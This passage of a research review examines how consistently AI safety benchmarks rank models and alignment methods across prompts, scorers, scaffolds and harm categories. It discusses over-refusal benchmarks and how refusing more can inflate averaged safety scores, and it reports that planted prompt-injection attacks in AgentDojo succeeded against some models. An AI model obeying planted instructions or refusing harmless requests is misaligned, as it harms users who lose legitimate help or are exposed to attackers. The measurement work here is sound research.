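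Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, ran 12 models on four benchmarks and found that the models' order was stable within one benchmark but not across all four. That benchmark, AgentDojo, tests whether an agent obeys instructions that an attacker has planted in the data it reads. Four of its simulated workspaces, such as banking and travel, ranked the models similarly, with a Kendall's tau of 0.76 to 0.92. Across the four benchmarks, Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical, was 0.10, below the average of 0.25 for four unrelated rankings. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were among the safest models on AgentHarm, which asks agents to carry out harmful tasks, but every planted attack in AgentDojo succeeded against them. Grok 4.20 was the least safe on AgentHarm and the safest on AgentDojo. The low W somewhat overstates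 the conflict, because ten of the 11 models in the calculation tied at zero on a third benchmark, so that benchmark could hardly rank them.

In generalizability theory, the difference between a method's safety on one benchmark and its average over many has its own variance component, which only more benchmarks can reduce. In the earlier budget example, the methods' true failure rates had a variance of 16. Suppose half of that variance reflects general safety and half is specific to the benchmark. With unlimited items, scorers and training runs, the order on that benchmark would be perfectly reliable, but its reliability as an order of general safety would be 8/16, or 0.5. A second, equally precise benchmark would reverse the order of a third of all pairs of methods. Averaging four such benchmarks would cut the benchmark-specific variance to 2 and raise the reliability to 8/(8 + 2), or 0.8.

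### Five prompt sets crossed with five scorers

Khan and Hadfield-Menell separated two possible sources of disagreement, the prompts and the scorers, by grading the prompts from each of five benchmarks with each of five scorers, for 25 combinations. They tested 13 models, of which four had ordinary safety training, three had their safety training removed, and six were popular fine-tuned versions.

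For each of 13 models, Khan and Hadfield-Menell measured how much the share of unsafe responses varied when they changed only the scorer or only the prompts. The median standard deviation was 15.5 points across scorers and 9.9 across prompts. However, scorers mattered more for only eight of the models, and they call the comparison suggestive. The comparison also measures variation in rates, not rankings, so part of the 15.5 points may come from some scorers being equally harsher on all models, which wouldn't change their order.

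The rankings leave out the ForbiddenQuestions scorer, which flagged nearly everything. Across the remaining combinations, the six most stable models, including those at the top and bottom of the ranking, each had a standard deviation in rank of at most 0.8 places. For the seven models in the upper middle, the standard deviation was 1.3 to 2.6 places. The finance model that moved across nine places was the least stable, and two other specialist models, one medical and one financial, each moved across six.

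Agreement also depended on the type of harm. Khan and Hadfield-Menell ranked the models separately on each category, such as fraud or privacy, and calculated two correlations. One compares rankings on the same harm from different benchmarks. The other compares rankings on different harms from the same benchmark. If the scores reflect the harm more than the benchmark, the first should be higher:

| Harm | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
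|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Fraud and deception | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Malware | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Financial advice | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Political campaigning | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Privacy | 0.29 | 0.69 |

Only four of the ten categories passed, each by 0.03 or less. Having too few privacy prompts can't fully explain the 0.29, because noisy privacy scores would also have lowered the 0.69. The benchmarks probably define these harms differently. Khan and Hadfield-Menell read the prompts that the scorers disagreed on most and found many borderline cases, such as a model explaining how data breaches expose people without giving usable steps. They matched categories by name only, so two "privacy" sets may also cover different topics.

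### Six models, four benchmarks and three scaffolds

A scaffold is software that runs a model as an agent, for example by splitting a task and calling the model on each part. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, David Gringras gave six models the same benchmark items directly and through three scaffolds. The first scaffold lets the model reason in steps with simple tools, the second adds a critic, and the third, called map-reduce, splits a question into sub-questions and combines the answers. The four benchmarks cover social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy, and telling harmful requests from harmless ones. After exclusions, the study had 60,112 scored responses.

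The choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation in outcomes, and the choice of scaffold explained 0.5%. Neither figure is much evidence about the order of the models, because a hard benchmark lowers every model's score. The interaction between models and benchmarks, which changes the order, explained 1.9%, slightly more than the 1.5% explained by overall differences between models.

Scaffolds can change the order too. On sycophancy, a map-reduce scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's measured safety by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. It usually dropped the multiple-choice options from the sub-questions, so question format may explain part of the change. In a separate experiment on question format, GPT-5.2 scored highest on sycophancy when the items were multiple-choice, and Opus 4.6 scored highest when the same items were open-ended.

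Gringras then estimated how reliably the average over all benchmarks and configurations would rank models if someone replaced both with new ones. The coefficient was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. By the conversion given earlier, a coefficient of 0 would mean that half of all pairs are in the wrong order, while 0.88 would mean about 11%. The data are compatible with both, so they don't show whether the order carries over to new benchmarks.

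The interval is wide because the calculation used only five models, and more responses from those five would barely narrow it. The estimate also shifts with small changes to the data, rising to 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark and falling to 0.00 if the records Gringras excluded as faulty are put back. Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite the study for "near-zero" generalizability, which fits the 0.00 better than the corrected 0.25. Gringras projects that eight configurations and 12 benchmarks would bring generalizability to 0.51, but this projection is based on the same five models.

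### What larger comparisons found

When few models are compared, two benchmarks can appear to agree or conflict by chance. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, at first saw a trade-off between AgentHarm and R-Judge, a test of whether models recognize unsafe behavior in records of other agents. Spearman's correlation between a model's safety on AgentHarm and its accuracy on R-Judge's harmless records was −0.64 with seven models but +0.02 with 18. If two rankings of *n* models are unrelated, the correlation between them has a standard deviation of 1/√(*n* − 1), which is 0.41 for seven models. Values beyond 0.5 in either direction should then occur about a quarter of the time, and Wang and colleagues saw them in a quarter of random sets of seven models.

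Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 for the main analysis. They grouped the benchmarks by what each is supposed to measure. Capability benchmarks in the same group ranked models similarly, but safety benchmarks often did not. Some pairs of refusal benchmarks and some pairs of bias benchmarks had correlations near or below zero. Among reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted agreement better than a shared subject. For example, one multiple-choice refusal benchmark ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like refusal tests scored by an AI judge.

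Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested how few underlying dimensions could account for 134 models' results on eight safety benchmarks. One dimension explained 47% of the variance and three explained 77%. For comparison, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one dimension explained 75% of the variance across ten capability benchmarks.

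Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call the first of their three dimensions refusal strictness. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two tests of refusing harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. Both correlated at about −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards models for answering harmless requests that look harmful. The second dimension, truthfulness, was almost unrelated to refusal strictness. The third, contextual harm, is less certain. It is based on two benchmarks that correlated at 0.58. These are also the only two of the eight scored by matching fixed phrases, so their shared scoring method may partly explain the correlation.

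A single benchmark can also measure several dimensions. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) found that three related dimensions fit models' HarmBench results better than one did, with one each for standard requests, requests with context, and requests for copyrighted text.

### From different models to methods on one base model

All these studies rank models from different developers, so they are only indirect evidence about alignment methods applied to one base model. Models trained from the same base share most of their knowledge and many of their writing habits, which removes some reasons for benchmarks to disagree. For example, if the base model handles multiple-choice questions badly, every method is at a similar disadvantage.

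But the methods' models also differ less in general safety, which can lower the correlation between benchmarks. In the example with a variance of 8 for general safety and 8 for benchmark-specific safety, the correlation between two perfectly precise benchmarks is 0.5. If the general variance were only 2 among close variants and the specific variance stayed at 8, the correlation would fall to 2/10, or 0.2. If both variances fell to a quarter of their original values, the correlation would stay at 0.5. Studies of different models can't show which case applies to close variants.

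The conflict between refusal and over-refusal may well be stronger among alignment methods than among models. Many methods work partly by making a model more cautious, so a group of them could differ mainly in how often they make it refuse.

### Tests of methods across benchmarks, base models and sizes

There is little direct evidence about methods, and most of it concerns helpfulness or mathematics. The clearest safety example comes from *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026). Fine-tuning Llama-8B on school mathematics problems made it clearly less harmful on SORRY-Bench but more harmful on BeaverTails-Intent. These results are averages over several training settings, so one lucky run is unlikely to explain them.

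In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) compared training methods on four sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 54% with plain supervised fine-tuning and 39% with SimPO, a preference-training method that came last of the five main offline methods. At 7 billion parameters, SimPO came first with 86% and supervised fine-tuning came last with 76%. Nine of the ten pairs among those five methods changed order between the two sizes.

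Part of that reversal comes from the scorer, which accepted only answers in a set format. Li reports that at the largest size, a more lenient scorer lowers SimPO's score by 4.9 points and raises supervised fine-tuning's by 3.9, which would shrink the gap between them from 9.4 points to about 0.6. A software bug had also made repeated runs identical. Li reran the affected methods only at smaller sizes, so the results at 7 billion parameters include no variation between seeds.

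Li also found a rank correlation of zero between GSM8K and MATH, a harder set of problems. This is weak evidence that the methods rank differently on the two, because the best and worst of the five methods were 0.54 points apart on MATH, less than the standard error of a single score on its 5,000 problems. The order on MATH was therefore mostly chance and would have correlated weakly with any other order.

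Changing the base model can also reverse an order. *ConfPO* (2025) lists helpfulness results for KTO and ORPO, two other preference-training methods. With Mistral as the base model, ORPO won 18.7% of length-corrected comparisons against a reference model, and KTO won 12.8%. With Llama 3, KTO won 24.7% and ORPO 17.6%. The order reversed in the same way on two other helpfulness measures. But each figure comes from a single trained model, so luck in training may have contributed.

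In *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026), the best way to steer Llama-8B's behavior was to combine a prompt with changes to the model's internal activity, but on Llama-70B the internal changes worked better without the prompt. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) found that the effect of parameter-efficient fine-tuning on safety depends on both the method and the base model, though only one of its pairwise comparisons was significant.

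None of these studies trains several alignment methods on several base models with repeated seeds and then ranks them on several safety benchmarks. With five methods, three base models and three seeds, such a study would require training 45 models. Testing those models on more benchmarks would take relatively little extra work.

### Poor measurement or several kinds of safety?

Two benchmarks may disagree because at least one measures safety badly, or because safety has several parts and each benchmark measures a different one. Before choosing between these explanations, researchers should check how much of the disagreement is noise. If two benchmarks reflect the same order but each has a reliability of 0.6 for the models tested, their scores will correlate at only about 0.6. Dividing the observed correlation by √(0.6 × 0.6) corrects for this. An observed correlation of 0.3 then becomes 0.5,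 so noise would explain some of the disagreement but not all.

When benchmarks of the same behavior disagree, poor measurement is the better explanation if they agree once researchers give them the same scorer or format, or if a model can score well without being safe. Wang and colleagues calculated that answering "unsafe" to every item of R-Judge would score 0.69 on the benchmark's main measure, higher than five of the 21 models they tested. *RSI Arena* (2026) compares a base model with ten models that AI agents trained from it. The base model did well on two safety tests because it seldom gave a coherent answer.

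A benchmark can also measure a real property other than its stated subject. For example, a question on BBQ, a test of social bias, might state only that Maria and John go to the gym together, then ask who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may choose John because it is biased or because it reasons poorly. Desai and colleagues found that model rankings by BBQ accuracy resemble rankings on reasoning tests more than rankings on other bias tests.

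The case that safety has several parts is stronger when tests of one behavior agree despite different prompts and scorers, but disagree with tests of other behaviors. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench meet this condition because they correlate highly with each other and negatively with OR-Bench-Hard. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and a separate jailbreak test across 19 models, after adjusting for the models' general knowledge, though the interval ran from 0.17 to 0.97. Data from real use would be better evidence. If refusal scores predicted misuse, over-refusal scores predicted users' complaints, and neither predicted the other outcome, there would be little doubt that the two scores measure separate things.

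On current evidence, refusing harmful requests, answering harmless ones and telling the truth look like separate parts of safety, so researchers should rank methods on each. The disagreement over privacy and bias looks more like a problem with definitions and test design.

### When a combined score is defensible

Averaging several benchmarks makes sense when they measure the same behavior, because their separate errors partly cancel. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) averaged three jailbreak benchmarks that ranked models similarly. It kept the other safety benchmarks separate; their correlations were mostly low.

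A combined score can also be reasonable when its parts are unrelated. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns. It adds up five signs, such as heart rate and breathing, that need not be correlated. A score like this needs a clear purpose and a reason for each weight.

Weighting all benchmarks equally is also a choice, and it can raise a method's average even when the method has mainly become less useful. Five of the eight benchmarks in Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' study test refusal of harmful requests, and one tests over-refusal. Suppose a method starts refusing more often, so that it gains 10 points on each of the five, loses 30 points on over-refusal and stays the same on the other two. Its average rises by (50 − 30)/8, or 2.5 points.

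For methods A and B, researchers can calculate which weights would change the order. A complies with 12% of harmful requests and B with 8%. Suppose A wrongly refuses 5% of harmless requests and B 12%. With equal weights, A ranks first, with an average failure rate of 8.5% against B's 10%. B ranks first only if a harmful answer counts as more than 1.75 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, because B's rate of harmful answers is 4 points lower and its rate of wrongful refusals is 7 points higher. Publishing both rates and this break-even figure lets readers decide for themselves how to weigh the two failures. If B had lower rates of both, it would rank first with any positive weights.

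The choice of benchmarks affects a combined ranking as much as the weights do. Wang (2026), in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, split 12 capability benchmarks into random halves 500 times, and different models ranked first on the two halves in 92% of the splits. Wang argues that adding items to the same benchmarks would not fix this, because the missing information concerns abilities that those benchmarks don't test. The leading models were close in score, so small differences were enough to change which came first, and the same is likely when two alignment methods are nearly tied. Researchers who rank methods by a combined safety score can leave out each benchmark in turn and check whether the order of the leading methods changes.
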